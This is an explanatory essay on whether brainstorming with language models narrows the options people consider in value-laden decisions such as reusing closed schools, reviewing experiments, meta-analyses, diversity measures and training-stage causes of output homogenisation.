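# Does AI-assisted ideation narrow the options considered in value-laden decisions?

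## What does it mean to narrow the options in a value-laden decision?

AI-assisted ideation means using a language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text) to think up ideas before judging them. Firms brainstorm products and advertising this way, and a council officer could do the same with policies. People who work with a model often produce better-rated ideas, but different users' ideas become more alike. How far that finding applies to policy and ethics depends partly on what "narrower" means there, and the word can refer to several things that can happen separately.

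### An empty school building

The Salt Lake City School District in Utah shut four schools in 2024 as enrolment fell. *Don’t sell the closed schools, consultant tells Salt Lake City School District* (Anderson, 2026) describes the argument over three of the empty sites, which cost the district $490,500 to maintain the previous year and bring in no rent. The local symphony and opera company wants rehearsal and storage space for about two years. A church wants a permanent home with room for about 800 people, and another group has proposed preschool programmes. A community group would like senior housing, affordable homes to buy and green space. The district's consultant, the real estate firm JLL, suggested splitting each site between public open space and either housing or family services.

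Each of these uses is an option, meaning a course of action that somebody could choose. A consideration is a reason, value or affected interest that bears on the choice, such as the $490,500, the zoning rules, the shortage of family-sized homes or the neighbours who already use one school's field as a dog park.

A single consideration can separate two options that look nearly the same. Hackney Council points out in *Repurposing vacant primary schools* that using its closed London schools for temporary housing would allow them to become schools again if pupil numbers recover, which is a reason to prefer temporary homes to permanent ones. A consideration can also be a reason to act without favouring any particular use. Inside Housing's *London council draws up plan to repurpose closed schools into temporary accommodation* reports that Hackney was spending around £1m a year on caretakers and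 other costs of holding its empty schools, and almost any tenant would help reduce that spending.

People can consider many options but weigh few considerations, or the reverse. A council might list a dozen uses for a property and compare them only on revenue, or think hard about heritage, fairness and traffic but look at just two uses. In research on public deliberation, *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) also distinguishes considerations, such as values and arguments, from the practical solutions that people prefer.

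The option space is the set of courses of action that a person, a group or a whole population of decision-makers actually considers. Even without AI, it is usually much smaller than the set of things they could do. When the University of Wisconsin closed its Waukesha campus, an open house offered residents a sticky-dot vote on styles of housing "rather than a community-wide brainstorm", according to Planning Magazine's *When Classrooms Close, New Opportunities Open*. Residents could choose between kinds of homes, but the vote didn't include a maker space, a job-training centre or an adult day care service, all of which other American cities have put into former schools. The county had a respectable reason to focus on housing, which is in short supply there, but the option space was still narrow.

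### Why nobody can check the answer

A decision is value-laden when informed people can reasonably disagree about it because they weigh goods differently, so no answer can be checked as correct. Rittel and Webber (1973) argued in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* that this is true of public policy in general, where responses to social problems "cannot be meaningfully correct or false".

Much of the school decision can still be checked against facts. JLL's first recommended step was to stress-test the district's enrolment forecasts before declaring any site surplus, and actual enrolment will show whether those forecasts were accurate. But even if everyone had a perfect forecast, a resident who cares most about open space would still choose differently from one who wants teachers to be able to live near their work.

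Some philosophers go further and hold that certain options are incomparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) explains that a comparison needs a "covering consideration", the respect in which one thing is better than another. A park and a preschool are easy to rank by the rent they bring in, but perhaps neither is worth more to the neighbourhood. They may not be equal either. If they were, slightly nicer furniture would make the preschool better than the park, which seems implausible. Some philosophers accept this "small improvement argument" as proof of incomparability, and others think it shows only that "better" is vague. A decision can be value-laden whichever side is right, because reasonable disagreement is enough to make it so.

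Losing an option therefore matters more when a decision has no single right answer. Ten people who all find the one right answer to a problem lose nothing by agreeing, but if they all overlook a possible use for an empty school, it may be the one that some residents would have put first. Anyone who accepts pluralism, the view that several reasonable and conflicting value systems exist and should have a place in collective decisions, also has a political reason to mind this loss.

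### Four levels of narrowing

Narrowing can happen within one person's list, as when an officer who would have written down eight uses for the school writes down four. It can also happen across people, as when every planner in the office produces a list of the usual length but the lists contain the same things. Collective diversity is how much the ideas of different people differ when pooled, and homogenisation is a fall in that diversity.

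Options can also narrow across models. A planner who distrusts one chatbot may ask another developer's chatbot and get much the same suggestions. This is called inter-model homogeneity. Finally, options can narrow across organisations. In an algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same model, a hundred councils might give their members near-identical lists of options, even if the discussion within each council is lively.

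A shared list of options can come from a government as well as from an algorithm. The British government has planned a national framework for spare school space in England, and six councils are testing it. *Six councils selected to test new uses for surplus school space*, in Education Business, lists possible uses that the government has identified, including nurseries, youth facilities, neighbourhood health services and provision for pupils with special needs. Such a list may well give each council more options to consider while making the options more alike across councils.

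Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, measured the diversity of ideas both within and across individual people and model sessions. They asked 99 people and 99 separate sessions of OpenAI's GPT-4o for ten fitness-product ideas each, then sorted every idea by industry context, psychological need and product form. Over ten ideas, people and model sessions reached new categories at almost the same rate, about 1.02 per idea. When pooled, however, the people's ideas covered 208 combinations of categories, compared with 89 for the model's. This shows that model sessions can match people in diversity individually but be less diverse collectively, a gap that inspecting sessions one at a time would miss. Because the model worked alone, the study leaves open what happens when people use its help.

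The number of options each group considers can rise while the number of distinct options across all groups falls. For example, ten councils might each have an empty school to fill. Unaided, each lists three options. Some of the thirty entries overlap, so the joint list has 18 distinct options. With a language model, each council lists six options. Five are the same everywhere (say, housing, a nursery, a community centre, a clinic and offices), and the sixth varies among four others. Each council now has twice as many options, but the joint list has halved to nine.

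Each of these councils could truthfully report that AI had doubled the number of options it considered, from three to six. But the halving of the joint list, from 18 options to nine, assumes that the model's list replaces each council's own. Under that assumption, at least nine options that some council would have thought of unaided are missing from every council's list. If each council had instead kept its own three options and added the model's six, the joint list would have had at least 18.

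The length of the joint list also depends on the variety of models the councils use. Suppose five of the councils switch to a second model. If that model draws on the same nine options, the joint list stays at nine or below. If its five standard suggestions and its pool of four are all new, the joint list can rise back to 18, though each council still sees only six. These counts don't measure whether the nine are better than the options they displaced, some of which may have been hopeless.

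### How researchers measure variety

Real ideas do not arrive with labels on, so researchers need some way to decide how different two texts are. Most start from embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, such that texts close in meaning get similar numbers. Embedding similarity is usually the cosine of the angle between two of these lists, with 1 as the maximum. Subtracting it from 1 gives a distance, $d_{ij}$, between texts *i* and *j*. The commonest measure of diversity is the average of that distance over all pairs in a pool of *n* texts, which *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) writes as

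$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} d_{ij}$$

The same paper also uses the texts' average distance from the centre of the pool, which is the text with the smallest total distance to all the others.

The alternative is to count distinct options. *More Is Not More* (2026), a study of opinion diversity in simulations, groups texts using a similarity threshold of 0.65 and counts the groups. It also reports an "effective number" of distinct items, a smoother count in which an option that appears once adds less than one that appears often.

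These measures can give very different sizes for the same loss. The table applies them to the ten councils, scoring two entries as 0 apart if they name the same option and 1 apart otherwise. Without AI, twelve options are assumed to appear on two lists each and six on one list each. With AI, the four pooled options go to three, three, two and two councils.

| Measure | Unaided | With AI | Change |
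|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct options | 18 | 9 | −50% |
| Effective number of options | 17.2 | 7.5 | −56% |
| Average pairwise distance | 0.97 | 0.87 | −11% |
| Average distance from the most central entry | 0.93 | 0.83 | −11% |

The average pairwise distance hardly changes because, with nine different options among the entries, two entries picked at random still usually differ. Many options can therefore disappear while the average embedding distance falls by only a small percentage.

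*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 such measures on three components of diversity: variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly items are spread over them) and disparity (how different the categories are from one another). The councils lose variety, and they also lose balance because five options now fill most of the lists. Disparity depends on how different the remaining options are, and nine styles of housing would make a much poorer joint list than nine unrelated uses. In the paper's tests, average pairwise distance did worse than several alternatives on all three components.

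Embedding distances often misrepresent how different two ideas are. In the study by Deng and colleagues, two people suggested eating more fruit and vegetables in different words, and their ideas had a similarity of only 0.37. A smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, both suggested by the model, scored 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and a companion app. Because people vary their wording more than the model does, embeddings exaggerate how much more varied their ideas are. On one embedding measure, the standardised gap between people and the model was roughly two to three times as large as on the category counts. The conditions ranked in the same order on both, which suggests that embedding studies tend to overstate a real gap.

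*StructSim* (Yang, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem with ideas for washing clothes in less water. Cleaning with pressurised carbon dioxide and cleaning with near-critical water share a mechanism, a pressurised fluid, and experts judged them similar, but embeddings picked up the difference in vocabulary. Breaking each idea into its purpose, mechanism and implementation improved agreement with expert judgments by 31% over the embedding baseline.

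Policy proposals pose a worse problem, because a small change of wording can reverse their meaning. "Sell the school" and "do not sell the school" are similar as texts. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a sentence about grant funding has a similarity of 0.96 to a harmless rewording and 0.98 to its own negation. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, used a statement that something should be legal and that religion should be kept out of politics. A version that said "illegal" and reversed the point about religion scored 0.87 for similarity to the original, while a restatement of the original view in different words scored 0.82.

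Blair and colleagues then built 875 test cases of this kind. Four embedding models placed the like-minded statement closer in only 6% to 48% of them, where chance would give 50%. These cases were designed to be hard. On ordinary material from online deliberations, the same models ordered people's preferences correctly 58% to 65% of the time, which shows some signal, but not much. People who disagree sharply in a shared vocabulary will look homogeneous, which is the opposite of the error with the fitness ideas.

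Counting concepts avoids some of this, but somebody has to decide what counts as one concept, and that decision is partly a value judgement. Housing, for example, could count as one option for an empty school or as several. JLL's theoretical maximums ran from 34 homes on one site to 1,392 apartments on another. Half of the survey respondents who answered about Hawthorne, one of the closed Salt Lake City schools, wanted no housing there at all, so the differences between types of housing may not matter much to them. Respondents who did support housing wanted family-sized homes, homes to buy or homes for teachers, and did not want apartments, so for them "housing" is several options, some of them bad.

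Flechtner compares questionnaire answers instead of text. Participants rate a fixed set of considerations and rank a fixed set of policies, and the distance between two people is the distance between their answers. This measure captures people's positions regardless of how they phrase them, but it cannot detect an option the questionnaire left out.

### Narrowing and steering

JLL advised the district not to sell any of the three sites. That is steering, a push towards or away from particular options, and it left sale in plain view: Anderson still lists the church's interest in a lease or a purchase, and staff have proposed that the board vote only in June 2027. Waukesha's open house was a case of narrowing, with fewer options in view. (Engineers use "steering" for something else. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, mean by it getting a model to express chosen values at a chosen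 strength.)

A language model could narrow people's options without persuading them, or the reverse. It might suggest only three uses for a school and favor none of them, or suggest ten and warmly recommend one. Severe narrowing can settle a choice without persuasion, because people don't vote for a use that nobody has mentioned. A change in what people choose therefore doesn't show which of the two occurred. Separating them takes two experiments. One compares the options people consider with and without the model. The other gives everyone the same options and tests whether the model's advice changes which one they pick.

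## Do people who brainstorm with AI end up with more similar ideas?

People who brainstorm with AI usually end up with more similar ideas, though the size of the effect depends on the task, how they use the model, and what they would have done without it. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers randomly assign people to do a creative task with or without a language model, then measure how good each idea is and how similar different people's ideas are. These experiments record only what people hand in, which is a rough guide to the options they considered, since someone may weigh five plots and write up only one.

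### Short stories

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. One group worked unaided. A second group could press a button to get one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and a third could get up to five. They couldn't paste the ideas into their stories or ask the model their own questions. About 88% of those with access asked for at least one idea.

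Another 600 people each read and scored six stories, without yet knowing which writers had access to AI. They scored novelty by how novel, original and rare a story seemed, and usefulness by how well it suited its audience and how likely it was to become a published book. Access to one AI idea raised novelty scores by 5.4% and usefulness scores by 3.7%, while access to five raised them by 8.1% and 9.0%.

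The less creative writers gained the most. Before starting, everyone took a short creativity test, which involved naming ten words as different from one another as possible. High scorers wrote highly rated stories in all three groups, and AI made little difference to them. Among low scorers, access to five AI ideas raised the stories' novelty by 10.7% and usefulness by 11.5%, which brought them level with those of the high scorers.

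Doshi and Hauser then compared the embedding of each story with the average embedding of all the other stories in its group, scoring similarity from 0 to 100. Access to one AI idea raised this score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. The scores of the unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points, so the increases amount to 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. Access to five ideas instead of one improved the stories' ratings further but reduced their similarity only slightly.

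The writers' stories were also about 5% closer to the AI idea they had seen than unaided stories were to an AI idea picked at random. This is anchoring, in which people's ideas stay close to the first one they see. The study's design may have increased the convergence, because every request for a sea story sent GPT-4 the same one-sentence prompt. People who write their own prompts might get more varied suggestions.

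### Individual gain and collective loss

Doshi and Hauser compare their result to a social dilemma, a situation such as overfishing in which each person does better by acting a certain way but everyone is worse off if they all do. Each writer has a reason to ask the model for ideas because doing so leads to a better-rated story. If most writers do this, readers get books that resemble one another, but each writer still has the same reason to ask.

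The experiment measured the individual gain and the collective loss, but it didn't test whether the dilemma would last. Readers saw a random mix of stories, so they often judged AI-aided stories alongside unaided ones. If most stories were AI-aided, readers might find each of them less novel. The individual gain would then shrink, and some writers would have a reason to stop using the model.

The dilemma is harder to resolve when the person who gains doesn't bear the loss. A planner who uses a model to write a better-received paper on how to use an empty school benefits no matter what other planners do. Residents lose out if no planner thinks of the use they would have preferred, and they are unlikely to know it.

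### Lists of ideas

Each of Doshi and Hauser's writers handed in one story, so their experiment can't show whether AI also narrows the range of one person's ideas. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, could test this because their participants listed as many ideas as they could in eight minutes. They analysed results from 33 of the 36 people they recruited. The tasks were to improve a stuffed toy or a jigsaw puzzle and to imagine what would happen if gravity became very weak or if fog hid everything except people's feet.

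Each participant did two tasks with ChatGPT and two with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with prompts such as "Turn it upside down". With ChatGPT, people produced more ideas, in more categories and in more detail. Each person's own ideas were about as similar to one another with either tool. But different people's ideas were more alike when they used ChatGPT, even though the instructions asked for ideas that no one else would think of. Participants also felt less responsible for the ideas they produced with ChatGPT.

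However, the sample was small, and the study compared ChatGPT with another creativity tool, cards that push people in random directions. The cards may well make people's ideas more varied than they would be without help. If so, the study overstates how much ChatGPT narrows ideas compared with working unaided.

### The brick and the fan

Byung Cheol Lee and Jaeyeon Chung asked people to think of gifts, design toys from everyday objects and find new uses for household items, with or without ChatGPT. Each person submitted one idea. Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT"*, reran the analysis on the original data and got the same results. In all six experiments, outside raters judged the ChatGPT-aided responses more creative, by 0.32 to 1.88 standard deviations.

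In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) used the same data to measure how much the ideas differed from one another. In one task, people invented a toy using a brick and a fan. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of the business school where the three work, only 6% of the ChatGPT-aided ideas were unique, compared with 100% of the unaided ones. The rest of the aided ideas shared concepts with someone else's, and nine people working separately named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

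The toy task is an extreme case, but the Mack Institute's *New in Nature* reports that ChatGPT-aided ideas were significantly less diverse in 37 of 45 statistical comparisons across five experiments. One experiment showed no clear drop in diversity. Meincke and colleagues suggest that its task left people little room to differ, even without ChatGPT.

It is less clear how much of this similarity came from people thinking alike and how much from people passing on what the model wrote. Lee and Chung found that ChatGPT's ideas got similar creativity ratings whether or not people modified them. Prochazka and colleagues added that, in one experiment, people who spent longer on their response with ChatGPT didn't produce more creative ideas. If many participants did little more than copy, the reanalysis mostly measures what happens when many people ask the same model the same question. That still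 matters, because busy professionals copy too, but it is weak evidence about people who work hard on the model's suggestions.

### Do the results depend on old models?

All these experiments used models that are now several generations old. Participants in the studies by Lee and Chung and by Anderson and colleagues used GPT-3.5, and Doshi and Hauser used GPT-4. Meincke and colleagues used both and, according to Axios' *Study* (2025), found GPT-4's ideas more diverse than GPT-3.5's but still far less diverse than people's.

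In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) also tested newer models, but without a person involved. They mainly compared 200 student ideas with 200 GPT-4 ideas for products that college students could buy for under $50. GPT-4's ideas were much more alike. When a language model rewrote all 400 ideas, 80% to 90% of the gap remained, so writing style explains only a small part of it. Newer models' ideas were more diverse than older models' but less diverse than people's.

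Evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that the problem has persisted since the early experiments. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared the personal statements of 372,793 college applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release. The later essays used more varied words but expressed more similar ideas. A comparison over time can't show which applicants used AI or rule out other changes in what they wrote about, but it does suggest that varied wording could keep an admissions officer from noticing that the ideas were converging.

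### What the pooled studies show

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. Because each study has its own scale, researchers first convert each result into standard deviations. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, used a version called Hedges' *g*:

$$g = J \cdot \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{AI}} - \bar{x}_{\text{unaided}}}{s}$$

The two $\bar{x}$ terms are the average scores with and without AI, *s* is the standard deviation of individual scores, and *J* is a small-sample correction factor slightly below 1.

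Holzner and colleagues gathered 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People working with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on creativity and 0.86 lower on diversity. If scores follow a bell curve, the average AI-aided idea was more creative than about 61% of unaided ideas but less diverse than about 81% of them.

The size of the creativity gain is uncertain. *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement*, a meta-analysis of 44 studies, estimates it at 0.54, but there are signs that studies finding a benefit were more likely to be published.

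The diversity figure is even less certain because only four of the 28 studies measured diversity. Those four had 1,017 participants in total and produced six results, which varied widely. The 95% confidence interval for the loss of diversity runs from 0.40 to 1.33, and removing one outlier reduces the estimate to 0.66.

de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, had much more to work with: 61 results from 19 studies. They also found a statistically significant loss of diversity, but a small one. A conference paper on the same 19 studies, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*, gives it as 0.33. On the same bell-curve assumption, the average AI-aided idea would fall below about 63% of unaided ideas on diversity.

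The gap between 0.86 and 0.33 is smaller than it looks, because the first estimate could plausibly be as low as 0.40. Several differences between the reviews may explain the rest, including the mix of tasks. Two of the four studies behind the larger figure asked for research proposals or business concepts, while de Rooij and Biskjaer also included visual art and open-ended exercises such as listing uses for a paperclip. Another of the four appears from its title to have compared stories by people with stories by models, rather than studying people who work with a model.

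The effect size, *g*, also depends on how each study scores diversity. Some researchers score every pair of ideas, while others score each idea by its average distance from all the rest. Averaging reduces the variation in scores, which makes the standard deviation, *s*, smaller, so the same fall in diversity produces a larger *g*. A review that includes more studies of the second type will report a larger effect even if the ideas have converged no further.

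The smaller figure is probably the better guide to a typical creative task, since it draws on about ten times as many results. But de Rooij and Biskjaer also found that the effect was stronger when people had to solve a specific problem than when they could say almost anything. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, gives the example of improving public transport, which is much closer to a policy question than the paperclip task is.

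### An experiment in which AI increased diversity

Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result in a larger experiment with 844 participants in 48 countries, reported in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*. Each participant saw six suggested uses for an everyday object, such as a tyre or a shoe, ranked them by creativity and then added one of their own. All six suggestions came from people in the comparison group, while in the other groups a few or many came from ChatGPT, with or without a label saying so.

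Participants' ideas then became suggestions for the next people in the same group, in chains of 20. This let Ashkinaze and colleagues follow how ideas developed from person to person, which they couldn't have done in a one-off experiment.

Seeing many AI ideas did not make people's own ideas more or less creative, but it made those ideas more diverse as a group. On a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that one group always scores higher, diversity increased by 0.31 when the AI ideas were labeled and 0.26 when they were not. Seeing only a few AI ideas had a much smaller effect, and only when they were unlabeled. Holzner and colleagues included this experiment in their review's comparison of human and AI creativity, but not in their diversity estimate, which is based on four other studies.

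The best explanation is that the comparison group's members saw one another's ideas, whereas Doshi and Hauser's unaided writers worked alone. The group's ideas grew more similar as each chain went on, but this didn't happen where many of the suggestions came from ChatGPT. Ashkinaze and colleagues think the AI ideas partly reset the convergence by bringing in something from outside the chain.

They also point out that their participants only saw AI ideas and never worked with the model, and suggest that passive exposure may increase diversity while active use reduces it. That may be part of the explanation but can't be all of it, because Doshi and Hauser's writers also had a fairly passive role. They couldn't question the model or paste its text, and their stories still converged. The task probably matters too, since finding uses for a shoe is open-ended, and de Rooij and Biskjaer found weaker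 convergence in exercises of that sort.

The way people work with a model also affects how similar their ideas become. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), one group let the model lead but went back and forth with it over several rounds, and the group's ideas did not become more alike.

Whether AI narrows a group's ideas depends partly on where those ideas would otherwise have come from. A model's suggestions can make people's ideas more alike if each person would have started from scratch, and less alike if they would all have copied one another. Policy staff seldom start from scratch. A council officer deciding what to do with an empty school may begin with what neighbouring councils did with theirs, or with the government's list of suggested uses. A model could add variety if every officer would otherwise read the same few case studies, but if officers would have begun by talking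 to people near the school, its suggestions are more likely to replace ideas that differ from place to place.

### From toys to school buildings

Designing a toy from a brick and a fan is like planning a use for an empty school in that neither task has a single correct answer, and different people may work on the same problem separately. A policy problem also comes with a budget, a site and a purpose, which makes it one of the more specific tasks, where de Rooij and Biskjaer found the strongest convergence. But some policy problems may be so tightly constrained that everyone would propose much the same thing even without AI. This may have happened in the one experiment where Meincke and colleagues found no clear drop in the variety of ideas.

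Most participants in these experiments, however, had no special knowledge of toys or sea stories, whereas a planner may know that the neighbours use the school field as a dog park. Such knowledge could keep professionals' ideas from converging, but it may also mean that they gain less from AI. In the review by Holzner and colleagues, people without specialist backgrounds became more creative with AI, while academic and business participants showed no clear gain. The academic participants' ideas still became much less diverse. These subgroup results rest on very few studies, but they raise the possibility that policy professionals who use AI would produce less diverse ideas as a group without becoming much more creative individually.

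Quality is also much easier to define for a product. A company looking for something to sell needs only one very good idea, so it may accept less variety if the best idea improves. Terwiesch and colleagues asked potential customers how likely they were to buy each of the 400 student and GPT-4 products, and 35 of the 40 highest-rated ideas came from GPT-4. On that measure, the gain in quality seems to justify losing some variety.

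Picking the 40 best uses for a school in the same way would require first deciding whose ratings count. A use that half the residents love and half hate could get the same average rating as one that nobody much minds. Terwiesch and colleagues also found that the further a student's idea was from anything GPT-4 had suggested, the less customers wanted to buy it, on average. That gives a company, but not a council, a reason not to worry much about the ideas a model misses.

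## Why do different users, and different models, arrive at the same ideas?

Nine people working separately all named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle", partly because they had asked the same model the same question. But people who use different models also get similar ideas, and people tend to stay close to the first suggestion they see, wherever it comes from.

### Many users, one distribution

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability, picking one at random according to those probabilities, and repeating. Two users who ask the same question in separate chats can get different answers, but both answers come from the same probability distribution.

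Suppose a model might suggest any of several uses for an empty school, and suggests use *i* with probability $p_i$. If *n* users each ask once, the chance that nobody gets use *i* is $(1-p_i)^n$. The number of different uses they can expect to get between them is therefore

$$\sum_i \left[1-(1-p_i)^n\right]$$

If 20 users each get one suggestion from a model that is equally likely to suggest any of 20 possible uses, they will get about 12.8 different uses on average, since some suggestions will repeat by chance. If the model instead suggests housing with probability 0.62 and each of the other 19 uses with probability 0.02, the average falls to about 7.3. Each of the rarer uses then has only a one-in-three chance of being suggested to at least one user, and it would take about 48 users to raise the average back to 12.8.

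Some real distributions are more lopsided. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) describes tests in which models had to choose evenly among several options but returned the same one in more than 94% of calls. If a model suggested one use for the school 94% of the time and split the rest evenly among the other 19, 20 users would together get only about two different uses on average. A model may well be less lopsided when someone asks it for ideas, though, because brainstorming is a different task from choosing at random.

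Users also word their questions differently. A planner who mentions the dog park changes which ideas are likely, and someone who asks for ten ideas will see some of the less likely ones. Deng and colleagues found that raising the temperature, a setting that evens out the model's probabilities, didn't make GPT-4o's ideas as varied as people's.

### How training favours typical answers

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. The result, a base model, continues whatever text it receives but doesn't reliably answer questions. Fine-tuning then trains it on example answers. In preference training, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and developers adjust the model to make the preferred kind more likely.

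Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute much of the loss of variety to typicality bias, a systematic preference for familiar text among the people who compare models' answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that when two answers are equally correct, raters still tend to prefer the one a base model is more likely to produce, and that collecting more ratings doesn't remove this bias.

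Even a mild bias can have a large effect. A common form of preference training looks for the model that earns the highest ratings, minus a penalty for straying from its earlier behaviour. The solution is

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for answer *y* and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Now suppose all the answers are equally good, but the raters' taste for the familiar adds $\alpha \log p_{\text{old}}(y)$ to the reward. The formula becomes

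$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{old}}(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}$$

The exponent is greater than 1, so likely answers gain probability at the expense of unlikely ones. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, training squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. A model that initially suggested housing 23% of the time, and each of nineteen other uses about 4% of the time, would end up near the 62% and 2% used above. Twenty users would then get an average of 7.3 different uses instead of 11.7, even though no rater thought housing was the best use for a school.

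Disagreement among raters is another problem. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings from 25 people for each of 750 answers to open-ended questions, and compared them with scores from reward models, which developers train to predict what raters will like. The scores correlated less well with people's average ratings when people disagreed or when the answers were of similar quality. Some of that drop is inevitable, because no score can correlate well with ratings that barely differ. But if a reward model scores one of two equally popular answers higher, training will still push towards that answer. Disagreement and ties are both likely to be common with value-laden questions.

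### Which stage of training does the damage?

Researchers disagree about how much of the narrowing comes from preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which fine-tuning on examples preserved variety but preference training reduced it. After training, 40% to 79% of the questions in one test produced answers that all meant the same thing.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) got a different result with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have released copies from every stage of training. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured variety as the average embedding distance between the answers. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

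| Training stage | Reasoning version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples | −62 | −38 |
| Preference training | −4 | −23 |
| Rewards for answers that a program can check | +4 | −5 |
| Variety left | 38 | 34 |

The reasoning version lost most of its variety during fine-tuning, when it learned from about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, so preference training had little left to remove. The chat version started from the fine-tuned reasoning version and regained some variety by learning from a broader set of examples, then lost it again in preference training. Another version skipped both stages and kept 93% of its variety. A developer who fixed the ratings used in preference training but kept a narrow set of fine-tuning examples might therefore see little improvement.

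Some of the lost variety was mistakes. On one coding task, only 38% of the drop came from correct answers becoming more alike, and the rest came from the model making fewer errors. Fewer errors can't explain the 63% drop in variety among stories, which have no correct answer. A model acting as judge still preferred the trained versions' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The wording became more varied while the content converged, as with the college essays written after ChatGPT's release.

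The reasoning version had one of its steepest losses, 78%, on PRISM, a set of questions about contested topics. Its answers there still often contradicted one another, so some difference in position may have survived. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the contradictions reflected a range of views or just incoherence.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trace the convergence to an earlier stage, pre-training. They asked a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which had received no fine-tuning or preference training, to complete a sentence beginning "Here is a metaphor about time", and its comparisons ranged from rubber bands to worms. When they put "Sure! Happy to help" in front, as a chatbot might, 87% of the metaphors compared time to a river. The model had therefore already learned to favour the river metaphor in pre-training, and a chatbot-like opening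 was enough to elicit it.

They also tried to train the model to use new comparisons. After fine-tuning on a set of examples that included one comparing time to a sandwich, the model never used the sandwich comparison and still compared time to a river 48% of the time. But a single example of a comparison that was already common in the model's answers raised its share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. This fits the formula above, in which training multiplies existing probabilities and so has little effect on an option that starts near zero.

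The experiments covered only five metaphor topics, and the fine-tuning used one small model. Five to seven copies of the sandwich example did eventually affect the model's output, and real training sets contain far more repetition. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* also cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's tendency to write about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its later training data. Later training can therefore probably create this kind of tendency as well as strengthen an existing one.

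Based on these results, preference training is one of several causes. Training also does not always narrow a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models, on some datasets, produced more varied answers than the human-written text they were supposed to match.

### Asking a different company's model

This would matter less if different companies' models tended to produce different ideas. Jiang and colleagues tested whether they do. They collected 26,070 open-ended queries that people had sent to a chatbot, ran 100 of them 50 times each on more than 70 models, and reported detailed results for 25 of those models.

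Each model tended to give similar answers when asked the same question repeatedly. In 79% of cases, the average embedding similarity among a model's 50 answers to a question was above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar answers to each question came from about eight models on average. Asked to describe a range of phone cases, models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Rewording a question didn't reliably prevent such overlaps.

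The similarity scores look high partly because Jiang and colleagues compare them with scores for pairs of answers to unrelated questions, which are only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary. When they paired answers from Jiang and colleagues' data that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the median similarity was still 0.70 to 0.72. An average similarity of 0.71 between two models therefore doesn't prove that they produce the same ideas.

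The objection explains only part of the finding. Pairs of different ideas scored above 0.8 in 20% to 32% of cases, but Jiang and colleagues' same-question pairs did so two to three times as often. Schaeffer and colleagues also counted ideas directly. They asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for 50 metaphors about time each, and a river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. However, time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity. Without asking people the same question, nobody can say whether the models' answers were less varied than people's.

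In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three creativity tests to 102 people and 22 models. Their main comparison used seven models, each from a different developer. The table shows the average embedding distance between two people's answers or two models' answers.

| Test | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| List creative uses for an everyday object | 0.738 | 0.459 |
| Write a chain of associated words | 0.835 | 0.534 |
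| Name ten unrelated words | 0.819 | 0.665 |

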